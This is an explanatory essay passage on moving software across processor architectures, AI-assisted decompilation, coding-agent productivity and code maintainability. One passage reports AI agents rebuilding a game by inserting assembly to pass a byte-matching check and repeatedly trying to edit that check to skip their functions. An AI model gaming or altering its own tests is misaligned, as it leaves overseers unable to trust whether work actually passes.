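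RISC-V suits controllers for the same reason ARM once suited phones. The manufacturer supplies all the software, and the buyer never sees the instruction set. Jon Peddie Research's *Infineon’s RISC-V AURIX platform is a major win for MIPS and GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that Infineon, a large maker of chips for cars, has chosen RISC-V for its next family of controllers. The processor designs come from MIPS, which once had a rival instruction set of its own. The choice casts doubt on the future of TriCore, Infineon's in-house instruction set, so here RISC-V is replacing a private design more than it is replacing ARM.

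Chinese chipmakers have a different motive, because an open instruction set makes them less dependent on foreign licences. Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers roll out new RISC-V server CPUs for AI demand* (2026), a report from a state-run newspaper, describes a 46-core server processor from the chipmaker SpacemiT. Jiang Yahan, an industry professional in Beijing, warns in the same report that customers may refuse a technically better chip if adapting their software to it costs too much.

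RISC-V has made least progress in phones, PCs and general-purpose servers. In PCs, the shortage of good machines has held it back as much as software has. *Ubuntu 25.10 to drop support for effectively all existing RISC-V hardware* (Holwerda, 2025) reported that Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, would require a list of extensions that no RISC-V computer then on sale supported. Like Arm's abandonment of the 26-bit layout, this broke compatibility when few people would suffer from it. By October 2026, Ubuntu's developers had announced official desktop versions for RISC-V, and software for running x86 programs on it was improving, according to *A big month for RISC-V* (Gloor, 2026).

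Avoiding royalties is a weak reason to switch for many products. Arm collected $670 million in royalties in the quarter when its licensees reported those 10 billion chips, an average of less than 7 cents a chip. Saving 7 cents a chip will not pay for converting much software unless the product sells in enormous numbers. Royalties on advanced chips are far higher than the average, though, and the largest licensees also care about who controls their plans.

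Qualcomm has both reasons, as well as engineers who already design processors. Jon Peddie Research's *Q3’26 RISC-V Market Update* (2026) describes a Qualcomm roadmap that came out during the litigation with Arm. Under this roadmap, RISC-V processors would reach data centres and cheaper smartphones in 2029, but premium smartphones, where customers have the most apps and highest expectations, only in 2031.

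## What does it take to move software to a new kind of processor?

Before Qualcomm can sell a RISC-V phone, somebody has to get Android and many apps running on it. Programmers can recompile the source code for the new instruction set, translation software can convert the old machine code, or a seller can put versions of a program for the old and new processors in one package.

### Recompiling the source

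A recompiled program runs at full speed because the compiler produces machine code for the new processor directly. Recompiling requires the source code and a compiler for the new instruction set. Every library (ready-made code from other programmers) that the program uses must also be available for the new processor, and the build fails if even one is missing.

A program that builds for a new processor can still run incorrectly. Suppose one part of the online shop's software stores a new price and then sets a flag that means "price ready". Another part, running on a different core, waits for the flag and then reads the price. On x86, every core sees the two writes in the order the program made them. ARM lets the processor reorder them, so the second core may occasionally see the flag first and charge the old price. The programmer should have specified the order explicitly, but nobody noticed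 the mistake because it caused no errors on x86. The code had come to depend on x86's ordering, which is another example of Hyrum's law.

Even finding the right source for an old program can be difficult. Chen, McGowan and Franz (2026) point out in *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* that certification usually applies to one particular file of machine code. Recreating that file exactly may require the compiler version that produced it, and the archived source may belong to a slightly different version of the program. Some manufacturers have also fixed faults by editing the machine code directly, so recompiling the old source would bring those faults back.

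### Translating the machine code

Binary translation needs no source code. The translator replaces each old instruction with one or more new ones that have the same effect, but first it has to find the instructions. An x86 instruction can be 1 to 15 bytes long, and programs sometimes store data among their instructions. In the shop's four bytes, 8d 47 05 c3, the third is the delivery charge. If a processor started reading at that byte, it would read 05 as "add" and c3 as part of the number to add. Programs can also work out where to jump while running, so a translator can't always know in advance where the processor will start reading. Finding the instructions in every possible program is as hard as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, which no general method can answer.

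A dynamic translator doesn't have to guess which bytes are instructions, because it works as the program runs and converts only the instructions the program reaches. But this takes time during the run, and every machine needs a copy of the translator. A static translator does all its work beforehand and usually has to guess. Chen, McGowan and Franz's *ElevatorII* (2026) describes one that avoids guessing by translating the program from every possible starting byte, so that any jump has translated code to land on. The output is 51 times the size of what a compiler would produce for ARM, and the paper found no way for the program to reach about 97% of it.

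They timed 11 benchmark programs on an ARM server:

| Method | Running time, compared with recompiling |
|---|---|
| Recompiled for ARM | 1 |
| ElevatorII, after a trial run | 2.48 |
| Box64, a dynamic translator | 2.53 |
| ElevatorII, without a trial run | 3.40 |
| QEMU, an older dynamic translator | 12.70 |

The trial runs used the same inputs as the timed runs, so the results probably overstate how well ElevatorII works. The tool also can't yet translate programs that use several cores at once, which includes most server software.

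Another kind of static translation uses a language model. In *Guaranteed Guess* (2025), a model converted x86 programs to ARM, and the results ran about as fast as recompiled programs and 1.73 times as fast as under Apple's translator. The programs needed only about 1 MB of memory, and the model worked from assembly, a readable form of machine code that makes it easier to tell instructions from data. A model can produce a translation that looks right but is wrong, so somebody has to test each result.

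### Shipping both versions

A developer with the source code can compile a program once for each of two processors and put both versions in one file, which Apple calls a universal binary. Frumusanu (2020), in *The 2020 Mac Mini Unleashed*, describes universal binaries as essentially two programs glued together. Each computer runs the version built for its processor, at full speed. The file is bigger and the developer has to test both versions, but users don't have to know which processor they have.

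Plug-ins make the move harder because, according to Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment*, a Mac can't mix ARM and x86 code within one running program. If a music program exists for ARM but one of its sound-effect plug-ins doesn't, the user has to run the whole program through the translator to keep the plug-in. A small company that hasn't recompiled its plug-in can therefore slow down a much larger program.

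### Apple's three moves

Apple has moved the Mac to a new instruction set three times, using a mixture of all these methods.

| Move | First new Macs | How old programs ran |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola 68000 to PowerPC | March 1994 | An emulator in the operating system, which Intel Macs later lacked |
| PowerPC to Intel x86 | January 2006 | Rosetta, until 2011 |
| Intel x86-64 to ARM | November 2020 | Rosetta 2, with full support through macOS 27 |

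Apple (2005) announced its move to Intel processors in June 2005, offered developers an Intel-based Mac for testing, and planned to convert its whole range by the end of 2007. It finished in 2006. CRN's *Jobs Confirms Apple's Move To Intel* reports Steve Jobs's estimate that other companies would need a few days to convert programs written with Cocoa, Apple's newer programming framework, and a few weeks for those that used the older Carbon. Developers who used other tools first had to switch to Apple's.

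At the announcement, a co-founder of Wolfram Research said that one engineer had converted its program Mathematica in about two hours. Another company converted its 3D modelling program, Modo, in 20 minutes. These were showcase examples. The magazine Sound on Sound pointed out that most Mac applications also ran on other systems, so their source code should already have been portable.

Apple (2020) expected the move to its own ARM chips to take two years, but it took three, ending with the Mac Pro in June 2023. Rosetta 2, which lets x86 programs run on those chips, combines static and dynamic translation. According to Apple, it translates some programs in advance and stores the results. When someone opens an x86 program, Rosetta 2 uses the stored translation if there is one and otherwise translates the program as it runs.

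Frumusanu measured programs' speed under Rosetta 2 as a share of their native speed. The best ran at over 90%, one set of numerical programs averaged 70 to 80%, and a test based on the compiler GCC ran at just under 50%. On Geekbench, a general speed test, translated code ran at 78 to 79% of native speed. MacRumors' *Apple Silicon M1 Emulating x86 is Still Faster Than Every Other Mac* (2020) reported that an M1 Mac running translated code still beat every Intel Mac at single-core work.

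If a new chip is s times as fast as the old one, and translation keeps a fraction c of that speed, old programs run s × c times as fast as before. For them to run faster, the new chip must be more than 1.28 times as fast if c is 0.78, and more than twice as fast if c is 0.5. The first Itanium could not meet this condition because it was slower than Intel's Pentium chips even before translation.

Rosetta 2 also seems to lose less speed than Box64, although the tests used different programs and machines. Apple's chips help because they have a switch that makes them follow x86's rules on the order of reads and writes in memory. Without it, a translator has to add instructions wherever a program relies on that order. Khayet and Morrison (2026), in *Arm Weak Memory Consistency on Apple Silicon*, tested the switch on 49 programs and found that it usually added no more than 3% to running time. The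 chips can also calculate two status flags that x86 has and ARM lacks. Dougall Johnson, who examined the translator closely in *Why Is Rosetta 2 So Fast?*, concluded that Apple had used hardware to solve the messiest problems.

Apple could do this because it designed the chip and the translator together. It also controlled the operating system, the main programming tools and which Macs went on sale. Once it stopped selling Intel Macs, everyone who bought a new Mac got the new kind of chip, so developers did not have to fear moving alone. Intel and HP had comparable control only over HP's own servers, where customers did move to Itanium. Elsewhere, Microsoft owned Windows, many manufacturers sold PCs, and AMD could keep making x86 chips whatever Intel decided.

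Control is only part of the explanation. The new chips were fast enough to make people want them, and Apple already had long experience writing software for ARM, including the iPhone's. Apple needed Rosetta 2 because it didn't control other companies' programs.

Apple always meant its translator, Rosetta 2, to be temporary. MacRumors' *macOS 27 Golden Gate Is the Last to Support Intel Apps* (2026) reports that macOS 27 is the last version with full Rosetta 2 support and the first that runs only on Macs with Apple's chips. Apple will keep part of Rosetta for old games that nobody maintains, and macOS 27 has built-in translation for Intel programs written for Linux. Otherwise, Mac users will have had about seven years before programs that nobody recompiled stop working on new versions of macOS.

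### Google's move to ARM

Google had over 100,000 packages to consider (bundles of programs and data, ready to run in a data centre). It planned to keep using x86 but wanted its programs to run on both kinds of processor, so that its scheduling system could send work to whichever machines were free. Ranganathan and Dobson (2025) say in *At Google, the future is multiarch* that Google's own ARM chip, Axion, gives up to 65% better performance for the price than comparable machines and is up to 60% more energy-efficient. These figures come from Google, which sells access to Axion.

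The fullest account is *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, by Christopher and nine colleagues at Google. They had nearly all the source and wanted the full speed of the new chips, so they did not use binary translation. They began with a few very large programs, including the databases Spanner and Bigtable, and met weekly with the teams responsible, who expected a huge job. Often almost nothing in a package would build at first, but fixing a few shared libraries cleared many of the errors at once. Many of the remaining faults were mundane, and one engineer recalled that "the majority of the difficulty was configs and boring stuff". Some tests passed only if decimal results exactly matched those on x86, and some programs ran out of memory because engineers had tuned their limits for x86.

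Moving only the big programs would have left many ARM machines underused, since the top 50 accounted for only about 60% of Google's computing. But the team could not even afford to meet the owners of all the others. It therefore automated as much as it could of a five-step process:

1. Fix the builds and tests that fail on ARM.
2. Set up automatic tests on both processors, so that later edits don't break either version.
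3. Change the release settings so that each package contains both versions.
4. Run the ARM version on a few machines and watch for problems.
5. Let the scheduler use ARM machines for ordinary work.

To find out what the work consisted of, Christopher and colleagues collected 38,156 commits, or recorded sets of edits, which together changed about 700,000 lines. They had Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash propose categories, refined these by hand into 16, and had the model assign each commit to one of them. The categories form four groups:

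| Kind of work | Commits | Share of commits | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting code to ARM | 378 | 1% | 3% |
| Adapting tests | 1,579 | 4% | 7% |
| Build, release and machine settings | 33,342 | 87% | 27% |
| Tools, monitoring, documentation and clean-up | 2,840 | 7% | 62% |

Build, packaging and testing files account for 84% of all commits. Christopher and colleagues conclude that translating code is only a small part of moving software to a new kind of processor.

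That conclusion is probably right for Google, but the 1% is a share of commits, which is a poor measure of effort. A tool called Rosie made 84% of the commits automatically, many of them by adding one line that turned on ARM for a package. Rosie splits a big change into separate commits for different owners, so the number of commits depends partly on how many teams Google has. Counting lines is no better, since 19 trivial commits account for a third of the lines, including one that removed a 57,000-line tool nobody needed anymore. Only 12 commits, with 49 lines between them, dealt with faults like the one in the price example, and any of those faults could have taken days to track down. Google had also spent years running tools that detect such faults on x86, and the count doesn't include that work.

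### Testing and rollout

Rosie ran the affected tests before submitting each commit, and usually sent it to the code's owners for approval. Another system, CHAMP, then ran the ARM version on real ARM servers and compared it with the x86 version. If the ARM version crashed or returned errors much more often, CHAMP stopped running it on ARM, reported the fault to the owners and tried again after 30 days. Otherwise it gradually moved more of the program's work to ARM.

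Christopher and colleagues report that the share of applications approved for ARM in one widely used release system rose from 4.8% to 59.6%. In early testing, 1.8% of applications had to go back to x86. The rate fell to 1% after the team fixed some bugs, and was under 0.8% in the final phase. Owners of the first 300 or so packages refused the change 5% of the time, and owners of the next 600 refused 0.6% of the time. After that, Google approved the changes centrally without needing each owner's agreement, which no vendor could do with its customers.

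By October 2025, Google had ported about 30,000 packages to ARM. In a December 2026 update to their post, Ranganathan and Dobson put the number at roughly 60,000, which account for about 75% of the processor time on Google's servers. These packages can run on ARM, but some of that work presumably still runs on x86.

### CogniPort

Rosie can make the same edit thousands of times, but it cannot respond to an unexpected error. Google built CogniPort, an AI agent that uses a Gemini model, to handle such errors. One part tries to build a program, reads the error message, searches the code, makes an edit and tries again. Another part does the same with failing tests. A third chooses which of the two to run. Each continues until it succeeds, gives up or reaches its step limit.

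To test CogniPort, Christopher and colleagues took 245 past repairs that people had made without AI, undid them one at a time, and gave the agent the broken code. It fixed 30% of the cases. It did best on failing tests, code that has to differ between processors, and differences in how processors store data. Memory ordering and performance were among the hardest areas, but the test included very few examples of either.

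The figure could be too high for several reasons. The team used only repairs that it could undo cleanly and test with an identifiable build or test, which probably left out many of the messier ones. A repair counted as successful if the build or test then worked, so a wrong repair could pass a weak test. The rest of the code had already received its ARM fixes, so CogniPort faced a single fault, whereas the original programmers may have faced several at once. Google had also trained the model further on internal code, which may have included the original repairs. The team checked some of the answers and found no sign that the model was reproducing those repairs from memory. It describes the overall result as only directional.

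Newer models have done much better. Ranganathan and Dobson report that a combination of Gemini 3.1 Pro and a specially trained Gemini 3 Flash raised the success rate on Google's evaluation set to 73.5%. The same weaknesses in the test may affect this figure, but they don't easily explain so large an improvement. A high success rate on single faults can still leave plenty of work for people. If a package needs five independent repairs, an agent that succeeds at each one 30% of the time will complete all five about once in 400 attempts, and an agent that succeeds 73.5% of the time will complete them about once in five.

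AI also played a smaller part in the move than these results might suggest. Ordinary automation and human engineers had moved most of the first 30,000 packages by the time Google scaled up its use of CogniPort, shortly before October 2025.

### What has changed since 2001

When the first Itanium went on sale, many companies ran programs they had bought as machine code. Much server software is now open source, so a company can compile it for any processor. Google rebuilds even basic components, such as the Python interpreter, from source.

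Compilers have improved too, but the programs they compile have changed more. Linux and a free compiler were already available for Itanium in 2001. Since then, phones, Macs and cloud servers have given programmers reasons to make the same source code work on both x86 and ARM, which has meant removing many assumptions about x86.

Automated tests let people safely change code they don't understand. Without them, Google would have needed an expert on each package, and the 2025 version of CogniPort could not have checked whether a repair worked. Few companies had comparable tests in 2001.

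Google also owns nearly all the code it had to change, keeps it in one place and decides where it runs. The software company Datadog had fewer of these advantages. It began moving hundreds of applications to Amazon's ARM servers in 2023, which took a concerted effort by dozens of teams. Owning the code seems to matter more than having a compiler. On Windows PCs, for example, developers can compile their programs for ARM, but thousands of separate companies have to decide to do it, and Microsoft still needs a translator, Prism, to run programs from those that haven't.

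Much of the work will not need repeating, because Google's monitoring systems and build tools can now handle more than one instruction set, and Google designs all new applications to run on both x86 and ARM. Christopher and colleagues expect a future move to require little manual work beyond installing the new machines and adding their instruction set to the existing tools.

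## Has AI made it cheap to rewrite old software?

Google had the source code for nearly everything it moved to ARM, and tests for much of it. Many owners of old software have lost one or both. To replace an old program, they have to work out what it does and write new source code to do the same, a far bigger job than recompiling. In 2026 hobbyists with AI agents did this for several commercial video games, starting from little more than the machine code the publishers had sold.

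### Rebuilding games from machine code

Programmers call this decompilation. It lets people study a game closely and change it. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* describes a decompiled Animal Crossing whose calendar can run past 2030. Matching decompilation, the strictest kind, requires source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original. Decompiling a game this way used to take years in many cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

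The developer Maurice Heumann spent three months rebuilding Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 shooter, with a team of AI agents that grew from 4 to 17. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports his estimate that the agents used 600 to 700 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. He put the cost at about €1,200 with flat-rate subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 if billed per token.

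The first month produced nothing usable. Three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. The reviewing agent let the mistakes through because it had no objective standard to apply and was swayed by the comments in which the other agents justified their changes. Trying to salvage the work took Heumann longer than starting again would have.

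The team then switched to the compiler that had built the original game, and wrote a script that compared each rebuilt function (a block of code that does one job) with the original, byte by byte. Some agents got around the script by inserting assembly instead of writing C++, and some repeatedly tried to edit the script to skip their functions. Heumann banned the inserted assembly and had the build system detect any change to the script. Almost two months later, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched the original exactly. Heumann believes the 16% that were rebuilt but don't match exactly also behave correctly, and says the game runs flawlessly.

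Aditya Singh's rebuild of a 2004 test version of Resident Evil 4 went much faster, according to *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*, a report on the Russian games site Playground.ru. Agents running on Claude Fable 5.1 produced over 523,000 lines of code in less than seven days, using just under 20 billion tokens, and all of it matched. To do this, they also rebuilt a 1999 version of the compiler GCC and made a working model of a second compiler. Singh had a file listing the original function names, which helped. The finished source revealed the exact formula behind the game's hidden difficulty adjustment, which players had been unable to work out for twenty years.

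Earlier judgements about this kind of work no longer hold for newer models. Lewis wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that agents were a long way from doing matching decompilation on their own. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do much of it, but people had to clean up the results, which weren't worth the cost. Luke Street, who ran the tracking site decomp.dev, found that later models such as GPT-6 Astra worked faster, cost less and wrote more natural code.

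Some game makers now expect AI to make their games easy to copy. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest in case AI users reverse engineer it* (2026) reports that the Spanish studio Digital Sun postponed a public test of its next game in October. The studio feared that someone would clone the game and publish the copy first.

### Why finished games suit AI

A finished game is a nearly perfect test for a rewrite of it. Suppose a model gets a function right in one attempt out of ten. Without a test, nine out of ten functions in the new program would be wrong, and nobody would know which. A test lets the model keep trying, and its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 88% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 50 if the attempts are independent, though in practice a model may repeat the same mistake. Wrong answers then waste only computing time, which is why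 Heumann could use cheaper models that had produced terrible code before the script existed. Google's porting agent, CogniPort, relied on builds and tests in the same way.

The agents can also work on thousands of functions separately. A function that compiles to the same bytes as the one it replaces can't affect anything else, so r is 0 in the ripple formula. Nothing around the game changes while they work, either. Doctorow is sceptical of AI-written code in *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, but accepts that it can be very helpful when it stands alone, as in a one-off program to convert a batch of files.

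A byte-for-byte test has little use once the owner wants something different, and a program that passes it has all the original's bugs. The test works only with the original compiler and processor, so a company that moves from x86 to ARM, or from an old programming language to a new one, has to compare what the old and new programs do instead. It can run both on the same orders and look for differences, but this covers only the situations that come up during the trial.

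A match also doesn't prove that anyone understands the program. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Willison (2025) quotes Lewis's higher standard, that the code should be something a programmer of the period might plausibly have written. Many quick AI ports skip source code altogether and use static recompilation, a form of the static binary translation described earlier. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* distinguishes this from true decompilation. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* reports that such ports run at a basic level but don't let anyone add new features. Street closed his site's public index in October 2026, partly because people were using AI to raise their completion percentages without learning how the games worked.

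### The four costs of a rewrite

Replacing an old program involves understanding what it does, writing the new one, checking that it works, and getting people and other programs to adopt it. Dubach (2026), a blogger, puts writing at 25 to 35% of the work of developing software, which is a rough figure. If writing is a share w of the total work and AI divides that share by s, the total falls by w × (1 − 1/s). With w at 30%, the saving can't exceed 30%, however good the AI is at writing.

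Suppose the haulage company from earlier wants to replace its twenty-year-old scheduling program. With invented numbers, the costs might be:

| | People write it | AI writes it | AI writes it, but review takes longer | AI writes it, and the old program serves as an automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| Writing | $60,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
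| Checking | $50,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Adoption | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $143,000 | $163,000 | $58,000 |

In the second column, writing costs a twentieth as much, but the total falls by only 28.5%. If the new program saves $30,000 a year, the rewrite pays for itself in just under five years instead of nearly seven. In the last column, which is closer to what happened with the games, it takes about two years. Understanding also costs less in that column, because agents can reproduce a rule without knowing the reason for it. The company would pay for some of that understanding later, when it first wanted to change the rule.

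AI can also reduce the other work, for example by explaining old code and writing tests. The work of adoption is probably the hardest to reduce, since dispatchers have to learn the new program and customers' systems have to exchange data with it. Heumann avoided this work because he was the only user. He is keeping the code private because the decompiled game is still under copyright.

Studies of ordinary software development suggest that checking has become a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

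A study by researchers at MIT and Wharton, summarised in IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, measured the same loss at successive stages between writing code and releasing it. Among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents that work alongside the programmer increased lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by 20%. The real gain may be larger than 20%, because counting releases ignores how much each one contains. Lines of code, however, overstate the gain. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that engineers without AI would have built less, or something different, so AI saved them less time than writing all that code by hand would have taken.

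This bottleneck would shrink if agents could do the checking, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that they can replace human reviewers. Part of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source projects. The share that agents fixed rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But those projects have test suites that show whether a repair worked. Heumann's reviewing agent had nothing comparable in the first month, and it approved bad code.

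### Experienced developers on mature projects

AI has less to offer people who already know a program well. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes how 16 developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they regularly worked on. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it.

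METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR considers the figures unreliable, but concludes in its progress report that recent models speed developers up materially.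 The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer applies to newer models, though nobody has a good measurement of the current speed-up.

Developers report large gains from AI. Respondents to a 2026 METR survey estimated that it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

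### Maintaining code over many rounds

After a rewrite, somebody has to maintain the new program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can extend their own code. Each agent writes a program from a specification, then changes it to meet new requirements added in three to eight stages. One task starts with a tool for searching Python files, which later has to handle other languages and more complicated patterns. An agent that built Python into every part of the tool would have to rewrite most of it at the second stage, which illustrates Hanson's distinction between architecture and content on a small scale.

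The agents never saw the tests. None of the 15 models in the paper completed a whole task, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed every test in only 14.8% of the 196 stages. This standard is strict because one early mistake can make all the later stages fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests of features that the specification described or showed, the best models passed about two-thirds of the stages.

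They also measured what they called erosion, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few functions. They weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a program might have one 100-line function with 12 paths and ten 25-line functions with 2 paths each. The large function weighs 12 × 10 = 120 and each small one weighs 2 × 5 = 10, so erosion is 120 out of 220, or 55%.

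Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-run projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the human ones. The agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose, meaning a larger share of its lines was duplicated or wasteful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since the human projects include famous ones maintained for years. Instructions to avoid sloppy code improved the agents' initial code, but in most cases it still got worse from stage to stage.

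The main result still mostly holds for later models. GPT-6 Astra has the best score on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%. At its highest effort setting, its verbosity was 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, so agents no longer have to be wordy, but its erosion was still 0.56.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used real projects instead. Agents had up to 20 rounds to update an old version of a program to match a later one, a change that had taken the original developers 233 days on average. Most of the 20 models broke working code in more than three-quarters of the projects, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided doing so in more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among those from 2026, so these failure rates are probably already out of date.

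### Does AI-written code harden faster?

Doctorow thinks AI will make software more rigid. He argues that code is a liability because its owner has to keep adapting it, so a machine that writes 10,000 times as much code creates 10,000 times the liability. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Florian Herrengt, who describes a team trying to fix the same bug for the fourth time. The person who built the feature has to ask Claude where the feature's data comes from, and nobody can tell whether the answer is true.

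Others expect people to throw code away more readily. After losing his first month, Heumann advised discarding bad code, because producing more takes little effort. In *Time to Wall*, the newsletter writer hundredmondays accepts part of both views. He argues that with AI, a program sooner reaches the point where nobody understands it, but that AI also makes large rewrites practical for a programmer who keeps the structure clean. He bases this only on his own experience, and doubts that more than one developer in ten could do the same.

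Two experiments tested whether agents find it harder to build on code that agents wrote. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted functions from real programs and had agents write them again. They then gave an agent a further task, using either the agent's version or the human original. Both versions passed the same tests, but agents usually did worse on the agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of complexity mostly did not explain the gap. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors.

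In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used sequences of three changes from 50 projects. Agents made the later changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier work and once on top of their own.

| What counts as success | Success rate on the agent's own code, compared with the developers' |
|---|---|
| The new change passes its tests | 5.6 points lower |
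| All earlier tests pass too | 14.0 points lower |
| The new change passes, counting only cases where the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and had not already solved the new task | 2.7 points higher (interval from 0.5 lower to 6.1 higher) |

Pan and colleagues conclude that the agents' code was no harder to build on unless it was already broken. That is evidence against faster hardening, at least over three changes, but it doesn't fully answer Patel and colleagues, who found a gap even in code that passed its tests. The projects Pan and colleagues studied were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, while the largest gap Patel and colleagues found was in professional software that needed edits to several files. Patel and colleagues also used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Agent-written code may cause extra trouble only in large programs, or the problem may have largely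 disappeared with newer models.

If people rewrote AI code more often, its lines should disappear sooner. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines that people and agents had added to 215 projects. Code from agents that a developer supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. People or agents changed code from Devin, an agent that works alone, sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent. This was true in only 3 of the analyses after allowing for the fact that one edit often changes many lines of the same project.

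So there is no good evidence yet that people replace AI-written code unusually often. But code that survives isn't necessarily good, since a line can last for years either because it works or because nobody dares to change it. To tell which, researchers would have to measure how much effort later changes take, as Eick and colleagues tried to do for the telephone exchange.

Hardening matters less if software is easy to replace, but replacement is easy mainly when good tests exist outside the code. An agent can then discard a tangled program and write another that passes the same tests. It can't preserve behaviour that nobody recorded, such as the totals ending in 5 that the bookkeeper's script relied on.

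## Which parts of an AI system are hard to replace?

Nobody has recorded most of what an AI model does either. Its behaviour comes mainly from its weights, and those numbers contain no readable list of rules. But an AI system has other parts too, and some are as easy to edit as the shop's delivery charge. Suppose the shop adds an assistant that answers customers' questions, using a model it rents from an AI company. The assistant relies on eight parts (the times are rough):

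| Part | Who can change it | How long a change takes | What may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold: the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions | The shop | Minutes to days | Instructions that suited the old version |
| Training code: the programs that set the weights | The AI company | Hours to edit, then weeks or months of training | The next training run |
| Data: the examples and practice tasks a model learns from | The AI company | Days to months to collect, then training | Skills that came from the old data |
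| Model design: the arrangement of the network's layers | The AI company | Minutes to edit, then weeks or months of training | The old weights, which may no longer fit |
| Weights | The AI company, or anyone with a copy | Hours or days to adjust, weeks or months to replace | Any behaviour that nobody tests |
| Chip-level software: short programs, called kernels, that do the network's arithmetic on one type of chip | The AI company and the chipmaker | Days to months | Speed, and sometimes correct results |
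| Chips | Chipmakers | Two to three years for a new design | Kernels for the old type |
| Products built on the model | Each customer separately | Days to years | Programs and routines that use the model's answers |

An AI company can quickly edit its training code, data and model design, because all three are files it controls. But the edits take effect only when the company does more training, so they don't change the model customers already use.

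### Why nobody edits weights by hand

The delivery charge appears in one place in the shop's source code, but not in a neural network, where each weight contributes to many answers. For example, a tiny network with two weights, a = 3 and b = 2, might calculate the delivery charge as a + b = 5 and the delivery time in days as a + 2b = 7.

The shop now wants to charge 6 and keep the delivery time the same. Raising a by 1 gives the right charge but changes the delivery time to 8 days, and raising b by 1 changes it to 9 days. The only solution is a = 5 and b = 1. Correcting one answer by 1 therefore means changing both weights, and whoever does it has to know about the other answer to preserve it. A large model has billions or trillions of weights and can answer more questions than anyone could list.

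Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the same problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) and called it the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changing one of a model's inputs may change the importance of all the others, and changing its training data or settings may have similar effects.

Training finds suitable combinations of weights automatically by measuring how wrong the answers are, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. But these adjustments can worsen answers that training isn't measuring. In *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how hardware shapes AI research, Hooker (2020) notes that networks trained on new data often get worse at their original task, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

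### What a new model can inherit

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its design. Most abilities usually survive because training starts from the old weights, but the model can lose some.

In distillation, a new model learns from an old model's answers. The two can have completely different designs because only answers pass between them. As with the rebuilt video games, the old system is the standard for the new one, but the new model learns only what the collected answers reveal. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* discusses a possible example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The model came close to the best Western models on popular tests but lagged far behind them in mathematics and hacking. Distillation could explain these gaps, but so could weaker training in those subjects.

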